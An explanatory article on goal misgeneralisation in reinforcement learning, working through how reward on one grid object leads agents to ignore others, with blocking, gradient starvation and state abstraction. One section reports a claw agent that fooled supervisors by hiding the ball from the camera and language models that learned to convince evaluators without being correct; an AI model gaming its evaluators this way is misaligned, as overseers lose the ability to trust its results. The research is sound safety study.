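# Reinforcement learning agents that learn to ignore unrewarded objects, and how they fail when the reward changes

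## The training setting and what goal misgeneralisation means

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by reward. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, a simulated maze or a robot's surroundings, and receives a number, the reward, after each action. Training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward, without showing it what to do. If only one kind of object in the environment gives reward, the agent can learn to act as though the others were not there. This doesn't reduce its reward during training, but the agent may fail later if the objects are moved or a different one is rewarded, because it carries on as before. Researchers have studied such failures mostly under the name of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skill in a new situation but uses it to pursue the wrong goal. The term fits only some of these failures, and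 a few definitions are needed to tell which.

### Observations, rewards and a small grid

At each step, an agent receives an observation from its environment, such as the pixels of a game screen, and chooses an action. The action changes the environment, and the agent then receives a reward and the next observation. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the general case, where the agent also keeps an internal state and updates it after every observation, so that the policy can use information from earlier steps. If the current observation contains all the relevant information, the policy doesn't need this memory. In most experiments on goal misgeneralisation, the policy is a neural network trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Roughly, PPO runs the current policy for a while, then makes an action more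 probable if it led to more reward than expected and less probable if it led to less.

The agent is trained to maximise the return, which is the sum of the rewards in an episode (one run from start to finish), with later rewards counting for less. The return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward for the first move and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.95, each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 5%. The environment and the policy usually both involve chance, so the precise target is the expected return, an average over many episodes.

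In an open 5×5 grid, the agent occupies one square and can move up, down, left or right; a move into the outer edge leaves it where it is. Touching object A gives a reward of +1 and ends the episode. The agent can walk over object B with no reward or penalty, and the episode continues. The discount factor is 0.95, and the observation shows the whole grid. Each episode starts with the agent, A and B on three different squares picked at random, which makes 25 × 24 × 23 = 13,800 possible layouts. An agent that reaches A on its nth move earns a return of 0.95 to the power n − 1, wherever B is. This is 1 for one move, about 0.86 for four, and about 0.70 for the eight moves between opposite corners. An agent that never reaches A earns 0.

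This is a sparse reward, one that is zero except at rare events. Some designers add a small constant penalty for every step to encourage agents to finish quickly, but this penalty does not distinguish between objects. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) uses a setting very similar to the grid game. Agents move through 8×8 mazes to reach an object of a particular colour and shape. Reaching it gives +1 and ends the episode, while any other move gives −0.1. Some of the mazes also contain a distractor, an object that the agent can see but that does not affect the reward.

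### Goals that training cannot tell apart

Suppose the designer of the grid always put A in the top right corner during training. Then "go to A" and "go to the top right corner" require exactly the same moves in every training episode. If A is somewhere else after training, the two goals require different moves. Any such difference between the situations in training and those afterwards is a distribution shift, and reaching the corner is a proxy goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines a proxy goal as a reward function whose best behaviour is similar to that of the intended reward in most training situations but radically different in some new ones. The paper first describes the environment without any reward, as a collection of levels (in the grid, each layout is a level), and then adds the reward function R.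 A distribution shift in the paper's sense changes how often each level appears but doesn't change R.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, use a stricter condition called goal-environment ambiguity, in which two goals have identical sets of best policies in every training situation. They prove that a training method may produce an agent that pursues the unintended goal in new situations if such an ambiguity exists, if the two goals diverge badly outside training, and if the method does not favour any particular agent among those that perform perfectly in training. The lemma establishes only that this outcome is possible. Which goal an agent actually learns depends on what the network learns more easily, which is an empirical question.

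Placing A at random on the grid removes the corner as a proxy, but some ambiguity remains. "Touch whichever object is not B" still agrees with "touch A" in all 13,800 layouts, and the difference won't show until a third object appears.

### Two definitions

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the phenomenon its first formal treatment. In their account, a designer trains an agent on a reward R. Some aspect of the environment then changes while R stays as it was. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the agent now earns little reward because it continues to act capably yet appears to optimise a different reward, R′. They call R the intended objective and R′ the behavioural objective. (An earlier version of their paper spoke of "objective robustness failure", a name that still turns up in older discussions. They dropped it so as not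 to have two terms for one thing, and to avoid confusion with rewards that the designer has specified badly.)

"Acts capably" and "appears to optimise" could mean almost anything without some test, and the test that Langosco and colleagues adopt compares two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes. On one explanation the path comes from something pursuing a goal, an "agent" in a narrow sense. On the other it comes from a "device", a policy that nobody has optimised for anything. Each explanation assigns the path a probability, averaged over the candidate goals or the candidate devices:

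p_agt(τ) = Σ p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R), summed over reward functions R

p_dev(τ) = Σ p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d), summed over devices d

Here the η terms are prior weights, chosen before the path is observed. A policy misgeneralises its goal if its reward in the test environment is low and p_agt(τ) exceeds p_dev(τ) on average over the paths it takes there. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each candidate R′.

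Langosco and colleagues computed this for a gridworld with four moves and one candidate goal per accessible square. The start and goal positions were fixed during training. A policy that kept walking to the goal's old square after the goal had moved had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent. A policy that had memorised one route and moved at random everywhere else scored 0.07. But a policy that reached the goal wherever it was placed also scored 0.9999, so the calculation shows whether a policy is competent but not whether it pursues the right goal, which has to be determined by the clause about low reward. They acknowledge that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments and that a sensible prior over goals is hard to write down. For their video-game experiments they used a much simpler method, proposing a plausible R′, such as "move right" for an agent whose coin had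 always been at the right-hand end of the level, and checking that the behaviour fitted it.

"Low" reward is also ambiguous. If A is removed from the grid, every policy earns zero, so a low reward doesn't necessarily mean the policy is at fault. The definition in Friedl and colleagues avoids this problem by comparing the agent with the best that any policy could do. Their misgeneralising agent is optimal for the training objective in all the training situations. In the new situations, it is optimal for some other objective and falls far short of what was achievable on the original one. This definition is precise, but it requires optimality, which trained networks seldom achieve.

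Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, cover learning systems in general and add a condition that Langosco and colleagues do not impose, which is that the system must be capable of the intended goal in the test setting. A system is capable of a task if it could do the task well after a small amount of tuning, compared with learning the task from scratch. Tuning can mean training the finished network further on a little new data (fine-tuning) or, for a language model, rewording the prompt. Goal misgeneralisation also requires that the system's behaviour in the test setting be consistent with some unintended goal and not with the intended one. Behaviour is consistent with a goal if the system does well at that goal without any tuning.

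On the grid, the agent from the lazy designer's training walks to the top right corner while A sits in the bottom left. To test whether it was capable of reaching A, we would copy its network and briefly train the copy on layouts with A in unfamiliar places. If the copy starts going to A after, say, a hundredth of the training that a fresh network would need, the original was capable of reaching A and was pursuing something else. If the copy needs about as much training as a fresh network, the original lacked the capability, and Shah and colleagues would attribute its failure to that. The hundredth is only illustrative, and any real figure would be open to dispute, because "small" has no natural threshold and the answer may depend on how one tunes the copy. The condition is still useful, because it is odd to say that an agent prefers the corner to A if it has no means of finding A. The two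 definitions can disagree about an agent that is blind to an object.

### Incompetence and badly written rewards

An agent may also fail after a shift because it stops doing anything sensible, which is a capability failure. In *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) produced both kinds of failure with one agent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in the correct order, and in training it had learned to follow an expert partner that knew the order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a capability failure. When they replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it competently, and kept following even though it could observe the negative reward. This is goal misgeneralisation, because the correct order still earned the reward and only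 the partner had changed.

The distinction matters in practice because fixing capability failures can make goal misgeneralisation worse. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, consider an agent that plans using two learned models, one that predicts the consequences of each action and one that predicts the reward. Better predictions of consequences should fix many capability failures, but if the reward model is wrong, they also make the agent more effective at reaching the wrong outcome. Langosco and colleagues think goal misgeneralisation might be the more dangerous failure, because an agent that capably pursues a wrong goal can bring about arbitrarily bad situations, whereas an incompetent one risks only accidents.

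A wrongly specified reward is a separate problem, in which the designer rewards the wrong thing. Ngo and colleagues cite an agent that human supervisors rewarded for grasping a ball with a claw. It learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball so that it looked like a grasp. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this goal misspecification and gives an example from language models, in which feedback on answers made systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right without making them right more often. The simplest way to distinguish this problem from goal misgeneralisation is by the agent's score. An agent that exploits a badly written reward scores well on it while doing something its designer did not want, whereas an agent that misgeneralises its goal scores badly on a reward that may be well written.

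This check is easy to apply on a small grid, where the reward is a line of code, but harder when the reward comes from people's judgements. Shah and colleagues conjectured that InstructGPT, an early instruction-following language model, answered questions about how to commit crimes because of goal misgeneralisation and not because its training had rewarded such answers. Ngo and colleagues call the example speculative. To settle the question, we would need to know what the reward was for such answers.

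### When the reward itself changes

In all the cases of goal misgeneralisation so far, the reward function R stays the same and the environment changes. Suppose instead that the grid stays the same, with A and B placed at random, but B now gives a reward of +1 and ends the episode, while A gives nothing. The agent walks to A by the shortest route. Touching A no longer ends the episode, so the agent is left standing on A's square, which never happened in training. Its return is zero unless it reaches B by accident.

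This failure resembles goal misgeneralisation, because the agent competently goes to the wrong object and scores terribly, but the agent is still pursuing R, the goal that training rewarded. A policy without memory, such as the feedforward networks that Langosco and colleagues trained, gives the same response to the same picture, and no picture of the grid shows that the reward has changed. Even an agent that could see B and easily walk to it would fail in the same way. A score of zero immediately after a reward change is therefore not evidence that the agent can't see B or that it learned the wrong goal.

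A change of environment and a change of reward therefore call for different tests. After a change of environment, the natural test is to freeze the network, let it act, and score it on the old reward. If the reward changes instead, the agent needs some way to detect the change. It might do so using memory if its observations include its rewards, though the agent that followed the anti-expert shows that observing reward does not guarantee a response to it. More often, the experimenter resumes training under the new reward and measures how long the agent takes to adapt, preferably in comparison with a fresh network learning the same task. For the grid, this is also the capability test of Shah and colleagues, applied to B. If a little training on the new reward sends the agent to B, it was already capable of getting there.

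Brown and Young make both kinds of change separately. In some runs, they train an agent on one rewarded object and then for another 3 million steps on a different one, so the agent can learn about the change of reward. After training, they place the agents in mazes with pairs of objects, including colours and shapes absent from training, and record which object each agent reaches first, without training them further.

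## How reward for one object teaches an agent to disregard the others

In the grid game, touching A gives a reward of +1 and ends the episode, and touching B gives no reward. The training includes no instruction to ignore B. Whether the agent learns to ignore it depends on how training changes the network weights that respond to B, which we can work out by following one such weight.

### Following one weight

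The simplest policy-gradient method is REINFORCE, and PPO is a more cautious relative of it. After each action, REINFORCE changes every weight θ in the policy network by

Δθ = α (G − b) × ∂ log π(a | s) / ∂θ

Here α is a small step size, G is the return that followed the action, and π(a | s) is the policy's probability of taking action a in situation s. The baseline b estimates the return the agent usually gets from s. *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (2022) points out that an action can therefore earn a positive return and still become less likely if the agent could have expected more.

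The baseline makes the updates less noisy without changing their average, provided that it doesn't depend on the action (*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, 2025). The average stays the same because the derivative of log π averages to zero over the actions the policy might take, a result that OpenAI's *Extra Material*, a supplement to its reinforcement learning course, calls the EGLP lemma. The lemma holds because the action probabilities always sum to 1, so any change in a weight raises some of them by exactly as much as it lowers the others. If every action in a situation leads to the same return, the average update there is therefore zero, whatever the agent can see.

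Now reduce the game to a single decision. The agent steps left or right, and the return is 1 if the step is towards A and 0 if not. Let x_A be +1 if A is on the right and −1 if it is on the left, and define x_B in the same way for B, whose side is independent of A's. The policy steps right with probability p = σ(w_A x_A + w_B x_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability. The weight that reads B's position then changes by

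Δw_B = α (G − b)(a − p) x_B

with a = 1 for a step to the right and a = 0 for a step to the left.

### Absent, irrelevant and costly objects

If B never appears during training, x_B is always 0 and w_B keeps its random initial value. The agent has not learned to disregard B, and if B appears later, that random weight may make the agent move towards it or away from it. In real networks, however, a filter that detects red patches or diagonal edges may respond to both objects, so training on A can change the response to B even if the agent has never encountered B.

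Suppose instead that B does appear, but its side has no bearing on the return. The agent's chance of success, averaged over the possible arrangements, is ½[σ(w_A + w_B) + σ(w_A − w_B)]. The average update to w_B is proportional to the slope of this expression,

½[σ′(w_A + w_B) − σ′(w_A − w_B)], where σ′(z) = σ(z)(1 − σ(z)).

At w_B = 0 the two terms cancel. Single episodes still move the weight, as when the agent steps right and finds A while B is also on the right, but episodes with B on the left undo this. If w_B starts away from zero, the updates push it back. At w_A = 2 and w_B = 1, the slope is −0.076 and the agent succeeds 84% of the time, compared with 88% if w_B were zero. Training removes the reaction to B because it causes mistakes.

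This push weakens as the agent improves. At w_A = 6 and w_B = 1, the agent succeeds 99.6% of the time and the slope is only −0.003, about 26 times weaker. A good agent may therefore keep a leftover reaction to B that is outweighed by its much stronger reaction to A. This is one reason an agent's indifference to B doesn't show that its network has lost the information about where B is.

The last possibility is that touching B lowers the return. Suppose B holds the agent in place for two moves. An agent four moves from A that runs into B on the way gets a return of 0.95⁵ = 0.774 instead of 0.95³ = 0.857. If this happens half the time, the baseline settles near 0.816, so G − b is about −0.042 whenever the agent touches B. If touching B ends the episode with no reward, the figure is −0.43, ten times as large. Either way, the return now depends on B, the updates no longer average out, and the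 agent learns to walk round B. Somebody who only counts how often the agent touches B could mistake this for ignoring B, but an agent that ignored B would take the same route wherever B was.

If touching B has no effect, walking two squares aside to reach it wastes as many moves as walking the same distance to an empty square. The updates therefore remove any attraction to B that lengthens the agent's route, but they don't train the agent to avoid B.

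### How much B could be worth

Put the agent at the left end of a row and A at the right end, four moves away, with B in the middle column of the next row. The route through B reaches B on move 3 and A on move 6. Suppose that B pays a one-off reward r_B and the episode continues. The direct route earns 0.95³ = 0.857. The route through B earns

r_B × 0.95² + 0.95⁵ = 0.903 r_B + 0.774

and the two are equal at r_B ≈ 0.093. For any positive r_B below this, the best thing to do is still to leave B alone. In this layout, then, the best behaviour is the same whether B is worthless or slightly valuable.

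The threshold varies with the layout. For a detour of two moves, it is 0.0975 × 0.95^(n − k), where n is the direct distance to A and k is the move on which the agent reaches B. The lowest threshold on the 5×5 board is about 0.072, when B is next to the agent and A is seven moves away, so B never justifies a detour if it is worth less than that.

Layouts with B on a shortest path reveal more about r_B, because visiting B takes no extra moves. If A is two squares across and two down, with B in the middle, four of the six shortest paths cross B. An agent that gets 0.05 for B should always take one of these four and earn 0.905 instead of 0.857, while an agent that gets nothing for B can take any of the six. So if a perfectly trained agent crosses B on some trips and misses it on others, r_B must be exactly zero. If it always crosses B, r_B could be anywhere between 0 and 0.072. Layouts with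 B in a straight line between the agent and A give a lower limit, since the only shortest path crosses B. If the agent walks over an adjacent B to an A that is four moves away, r_B can't be below about −0.084.

These limits also apply to what an agent may learn from the original reward, where only A is rewarded. Consider a policy that behaves as if B were worth 0.05. It crosses B whenever it can do so without a detour, and only then, so it earns the maximum return in all 13,800 layouts. Nothing in training favours a truly indifferent policy over this one. The two behave differently if A is missing, because the policy with the slight preference then walks to B.

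### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour, have long studied this ambiguity. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) split it into two parts. The first is a matter of units, since multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to every state's reward, doesn't change the best behaviour in any environment. They also set aside constant rewards, under which all behaviour is equally good. They call the second part experimental unidentifiability, in which the observed behaviour is optimal under two rewards that would lead to different behaviour in another environment.

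Their example, which is similar to the grid game, is a small maze where an agent takes the shortest path to square x from every starting point. The agent may be rewarded only at x, or it may also get a small reward at square y and pass through y when it lies on a shortest path to x. Moving the walls shows which is true. In one new maze, the agent's route shows that y has value. In another, the agent goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11 steps away.

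Each environment constrains the reward function with a set of linear inequalities, and observing several environments leaves only the rewards that satisfy all of them. If an experimenter could design the environments freely, the number needed would grow only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error. A single environment is much less informative. Amin and Singh simulated 10×10 mazes in which one square had a reward of 10 and five others had a reward of 1, and even the best estimate from a single maze was wrong by more than 5 for some square.

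Changing how patient the agent is can also help. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) gives conditions under which observing two agents with the same reward but different discount factors narrows down what the reward can be. In the layout with the 0.093 threshold, a discount factor of 0.99 would lower the threshold to 0.020, so an agent that still took the direct route would leave a much smaller range of possible hidden values for B.

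Langosco and colleagues note that proxy goals create a similar problem in ordinary reinforcement learning. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* describes it in terms of selection. If the goal is the only red object, selecting agents that reach the goal also selects agents that reach red objects. So training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward. I think this description is safer than one based on inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes an agent that acts optimally for some fixed reward. A trained network may contain no such agent. The range from 0 to 0.072 describes which policies training leaves open, and doesn't imply that the network stores a value for B.

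### What a sparse reward adds

Until the agent first touches A, every return is 0, so with a baseline of 0 there are no updates. After that, an episode contains at most one informative event, and its reward gives credit to every move before it. If the agent wandered over B on the way to A, the moves that led to B also become more likely, and only further episodes correct this.

The agent also gathers less and less evidence about B as it improves, because it stops making detours. In principle, touching B once and receiving nothing is enough to learn that B is worthless, but REINFORCE only changes the probabilities of actions and doesn't record the reward from each object. If the game has ten kinds of object and rewards only one, training leaves a range of possible values for each of the other nine, and it places no direct limit on the value of an object that never appeared.

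A small penalty per step doesn't fix this. In Brown and Young's mazes, each ordinary move carries a penalty of 0.1, so a two-move detour reduces the reward by 0.2, ignoring discounting. The agent would therefore be right to pass up any distractor worth less than that, so the penalty hides more than the discount factor does in the grid game.

A dense reward for the same task could give +0.25 for each move that brings the agent closer to A and −0.25 for each move that takes it further away. A four-move trip would then contain four informative rewards instead of one, and the agent could start learning from its first step, so it should learn to reach A much sooner. But it would get no new information about B, because the rewards are more frequent but still depend only on A. It should also learn to disregard B sooner, since any step towards B and away from A is penalised immediately. To narrow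 the range for B, the designer would have to make the reward depend on B, for example by giving a small reward for reaching it and including layouts where the agent must choose between B and other objects. Dense rewards can also cause other problems, since Langosco and colleagues expect agents to be prone to learning proxy goals that give more frequent feedback than the intended goal.

### How the first useful cue takes the credit

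B has no connection with the reward, but an agent can also disregard something that predicts the reward perfectly, even A itself, if it has already learned to rely on something else. Suppose A is always in the top right corner. The corner and A's appearance then always indicate the same step, and the agent takes that step with probability σ(w_corner + w_A). The average update to either weight is proportional to σ′(w_corner + w_A), which is 0.25 when both weights are zero. If the agent learns about the corner first, and w_corner reaches 6 while w_A is still zero, this factor falls to 0.0025. A still predicts the reward perfectly, but the agent now makes so few mistakes that it learns very little about A.

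Psychologists know this effect in animals as blocking. The standard account is a rule that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972, which Sharp (2024), in *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map*, gives as

ΔV_X = β(λ − ΣV)

V_X is the strength of the association between cue X and the reward, β is a learning rate, and λ is the greatest strength that the reward supports. The sum ΣV runs over all the cues present, so they share one prediction error, λ − ΣV. If β = 0.3 and λ = 1, and an animal hears a tone before food ten times, the tone's strength rises to 1 − 0.7¹⁰ = 0.972. If a light then accompanies the tone, the two cues split the remaining error of 0.028 equally, so the light's strength never exceeds 0.014, however long training continues. If the tone and light had appeared together from the beginning, each would have approached 0.5.

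When cues compete from the start like this, each ends up weaker than it would have been alone, which psychologists call overshadowing. More noticeable cues gain a larger share of the strength. With learning rates of 0.3 and 0.1, for example, the final strengths are 0.75 and 0.25. But which cue is learned first can matter more than which is more noticeable. *Dynamic salience as a basis for behavioural meta-malleability* describes a hypothetical squirrel that learns to find fallen fruit by the shape of a tree in a season when the tree has no smell. When the smell returns, the squirrel disregards it, even though smell is the more noticeable cue.

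The resemblance to neural networks is partly mathematical. Gershman (2015), in *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning*, points out that the Rescorla–Wagner rule is a form of least mean squares, an early method for training a single layer of artificial neurons. The rule also has a counterpart to avoidance, in that B acquires a negative strength if A alone brings a reward and A with B does not.

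For deep networks, the corresponding idea is gradient starvation. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term for cases where frequent features slow down the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) developed a general theory for classifiers trained with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. Once a network classifies an example confidently using one feature, that example contributes almost nothing to further learning, including the learning of other features. The paper's main theorem shows that when the learning of two features is coupled, strengthening the stronger one reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one.

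They trained a network to separate two curved, interlocking groups of points. When they shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could barely separate the groups, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training didn't help, and neither did several standard regularisation methods or a different architecture. They also imagine a chess book that marks the best move in every position with a red arrow. A network can predict every move by learning to read the arrows, and then it has no errors left from which to learn chess.

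Another of their experiments is weaker evidence of starvation than it looks. They coloured images of handwritten digits so that colour matched the label 80% or 90% of the time in training but only 10% of the time in the test. An ordinary network scored 23.7% in the test. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so the digits' shapes could predict at most 75% of them, which made colour the better cue in training. Training could therefore have led the network to favour colour even without starvation.

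The closest evidence from reinforcement learning comes from Brown and Young, who trained agents on one goal object and then on another. If the two goals shared a feature, such as colour, the agents valued the second goal's new feature much less than they would have otherwise. This closely resembles blocking. Brown and Young connect it with gradient starvation, and the Rescorla–Wagner rule inspired their model of which objects an agent will prefer. They trained only one agent per training sequence, but the pattern held across many sequences.

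*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a short discussion post, conjectures that agents tend to learn simpler goals because more settings of the network's weights produce them. A commenter replied that the order of learning probably matters more. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) offers some support for the commenter's view, at least in image classifiers. Networks came to rely on a texture if it predicted the label very well early in training, and relied on it less if it was equally visible but less predictive. But the benefit of starting with a less predictive texture quickly disappeared when the networks were later trained on images where the texture predicted the label well.

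### Where the comparison with animals is loose

Animals also learn cues that nobody intended. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) describes rats that told the walls of a maze apart by the smell of the paint. They had seemed to be using slight differences in colour, although rats have very crude colour vision. But the Rescorla–Wagner rule gives a number to each cue on a fixed list, whereas a deep network constructs its own features and uses the same weights for many of them. The theorem on gradient starvation also relies on simplifications. It applies to two-label classification by very wide networks that behave almost linearly during training. The experiments go beyond those conditions, but they still study classifiers, which have no influence over the examples they see, whereas an agent's choices determine much of its training data.

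Blocking also depends on the learning rule. *Attention as Conditioning* (2025) derives blocking for linear transformers, a simplified version of the architecture behind language models, if they update their memory by correcting an error. Rules that only strengthen whatever occurs together produce no blocking. Overshadowing appeared under every memory rule in the paper but not with softmax attention, the standard kind. *Stimulus-to-Stimulus Learning in RNNs with Cortical Inductive Biases* (2024) reproduced both effects in a recurrent network, though that network was designed to resemble the cortex.

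The rule also doesn't describe animals very well. Gershman explains that an animal that has often met a stimulus without any consequence is slower to learn about it later. The rule predicts no delay, because the stimulus never produced a prediction error. The one-decision policy doesn't predict a delay either, because w_B might have started at 0 anyway. Whether a network is slow to learn about an object it has long ignored therefore needs to be tested on networks.

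Even blocking is disputed. Maes and colleagues failed to replicate it in 15 experiments. Seraganian (2022), in *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect*, attributes the failures to their methods, including the choice of stimuli. *Equidistant Landmarks Fail to Produce the Blocking Effect in Spatial Learning* found no blocking in adults who navigated a virtual water maze, which is a problem for the analogy because the agents discussed here mostly navigate too. I put more weight on the arithmetic of a shared error, which we can check directly in a network, than on the animal results.

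### When disregard becomes a fault

There is a good argument that none of this is a defect, because a large part of the purpose of learning is to disregard irrelevant things. The grid game has 13,800 layouts, but 600 if we leave out B's position. An agent that disregards B can apply what it learns from one layout to the 22 others that differ only in where B is. Pezeshki and colleagues make a similar point about gradient starvation. If the features a network has learned also work on new data, neglecting weaker ones may protect it from fitting accidents of the training set.

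Ignoring B becomes a fault if the agent will face situations where it could earn more by knowing where B is. The original game has no such situations, but they would arise if B became dangerous, if B became the only sign of where A was, or if B's reward rose far enough. The size of the fault is the agent's regret, the gap between the best achievable return and the return it gets. In the layout with the 0.093 threshold, an agent that keeps taking the direct route has a regret of 0.007 if B's reward rises to 0.1, and 0.37 if it rises to 0.5.

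## What the trained network still represents about ignored objects

When an agent ignores B, its network's inner layers may still represent B's position while the later layers give it no weight, or the network may lose that information before it chooses an action. The agent's indifference to B doesn't show which is true, and both kinds of agent earn the same return while only A gives reward. If the reward moves to B, an agent that still represents B's position only has to start using it, whereas the other must first learn to detect B.

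The most direct way to test whether a frozen network represents B's position is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the position from the network's activations. Even if the probe succeeds, the network may not use the information. To test whether it does, an experimenter has to change the activations and see whether the agent's actions change.

### Why the difference affects the speed of adaptation

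The one-decision game, in which the agent steps left or right, shows how much this can matter. Suppose we replace the single weight w_B with two weights, u and v, where u sets how strongly an inner feature responds to B's side and v sets how strongly that feature affects the action. If we leave A out, the agent steps right with probability σ(v u x_B), so it ignores B whenever u or v is zero. If a step towards B now gives a return of 1, the average update to each weight is proportional to the other weight.

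If u = 1 and v = 0, the network encodes B but doesn't act on it, and v starts to grow immediately. If both weights are 0.01, neither can grow quickly until the other has grown, and the agent needs about four times as many updates as in the first case to reach a success rate of 88%. If both are 0.001, it needs nearly six times as many, and if both are zero, it never learns. A real detector consists of many weights across several layers, so building one may take much longer than this. But a filter that responds to A's edges may also respond to B's, which would speed up learning.

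Wang, Miahi and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, ran a version of this test on real networks. They trained agents to reach one square of a 15×15 maze, froze the layers that produce the representation, and trained only the later layers to reach a different square. With ReLU units, the most widely used kind, the frozen features helped if the new goal was very similar to the old one. For less similar goals, the agent often learned more slowly than a fresh network. Features from a sparser kind of unit transferred consistently. Transfer never succeeded with a linear final layer, so information can be present in a form that a simple readout can't use. The input image showed the agent and the walls but not the goal, so the experiment tests what the features retain about places, and the results may differ for objects.

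Some evidence comes from the Atari game Frostbite, in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between ice floes. Davidson and Lake (2020), in *Investigating Simple Object Representations in Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents the usual screen images plus eight masks, each showing the location of one type of object. After training, they blanked out one mask at a time. Scores collapsed without the masks for the ice floes or the igloo, even though both objects were still visible in the screen images. The agents had learned to locate the floes from the mask and could not use the pixels instead, which resembles the blocking of one cue by another. Blanking the mask for the animals that give bonus points did little harm, and it raised the median score of agents that received only masks. Davidson and Lake suggest that chasing the bonus had distracted these agents from finishing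 levels.

### Which layouts an agent can afford to merge

The theory of state abstraction describes what a representation can leave out without reducing the return. An abstraction sorts states into groups and treats each group as a single state. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) compares five ways of doing this. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of an environment with states, actions and rewards.) *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman) summarises the results. The table applies four of the five to the 13,800 starting layouts of the 5×5 grid, with A as the only rewarded object.

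| What layouts in a group must share | Groups on the grid | Is planning with the groups sure to find an optimal policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and next groups, for every action | 600 | Yes |
| The optimal value of every action | 180 | Yes |
| The best actions and their value | 44 | Yes |
| The best actions only | 8 | No |

The 600 groups leave out only B's position. Grouping by the value of every action merges more layouts, because those values depend only on A's direction and distance and whether a wall is beside the agent. The 44 groups omit the walls, and the last eight record only A's direction. These eight groups are enough for an optimal policy in the grid, but in some environments the usual planning and value-learning methods go wrong if they start from groups this coarse. PPO searches for a policy directly, and Walsh and colleagues add that methods of this kind may still succeed.

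None of the four abstractions keeps B's position. Leaving it out is guaranteed to be safe only for the original reward. If the reward moves from A to B, an agent that can't tell where B is can only search the board. B is equally likely to be on any of 23 squares, and the agent reaches at most one new square per move, so its average return can't exceed 0.60 even if it remembers every square it has visited. An agent that sees B and walks straight to it averages 0.89.

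Walsh and colleagues propose solving several training tasks and keeping every variable that matters in at least one of them. This would keep B's position if B were rewarded in any of them. They warn that the method may discard an important variable if there are few training tasks or the new task is unusual, and the grid game has only one training task.

What the network represents also depends on whether it learns to choose actions or to predict rewards. *Reward prediction for representation learning and reward shaping* (Hlynsson and Wiskott, 2021) illustrates this with a 3×3 grid where reaching the right-hand column gives a reward. Moving right is always optimal, so a representation used only to maximise reward can merge all nine squares. Predicting the discounted reward requires the distance to the goal, so a predictive representation distinguishes the three columns. If the reward moves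 to the middle column, the predictive representation still works, but the merged one is useless. Learning to predict rewards wouldn't help with B, though, because predicting the reward from A doesn't require B's position either.

These results show what a network could discard without lowering its return, but ordinary training may not discard all of it. PPO adjusts weights to increase the return, and a feature that encodes B without affecting the action doesn't reduce it. Some other methods train the network to merge equivalent states.

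### Training a network to merge states

The strictest grouping in the table is called bisimulation. Two states are bisimilar if every action brings the same immediate reward in both and leads to bisimilar states with the same probabilities. Exact matches are fragile when a program has to estimate rewards and probabilities from data, so researchers often use a distance instead. For a fixed policy it is

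d(s, s′) = |r(s) − r(s′)| + γ W(d)(P(s), P(s′))

Here r(s) is the expected immediate reward under the policy, and P(s) is the distribution of next states. W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance over all ways of pairing one state's possible next states with the other's. On the grid, where moves have no random effects, W is the distance between the two next states.

If two layouts differ only in B's position and the agent takes the same route to A in both, the rewards match at every step, so the distance between them is zero. If the agent is one move from A in one layout and two moves away in the other, the rewards differ by 1 on the first move and again on the second, so the distance is 1 + 0.95 = 1.95. A network that represents this distance accurately therefore retains how far away A is but loses all information about B.

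Deep Bisimulation for Control trains a network so that the distances between its feature vectors match d. This can make agents robust to irrelevant detail, but Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021) found in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* that the algorithm is fragile when reward is sparse. Until the agent finds a reward, the reward term is zero for every pair of states, so a distance of zero everywhere satisfies the equation and the network can map every state to the same point. They proved that, for deterministic transitions, the average distance between states is proportional to the average difference in reward. The feature vectors can instead grow without limit, because the algorithm relies on a learned model of the next state.

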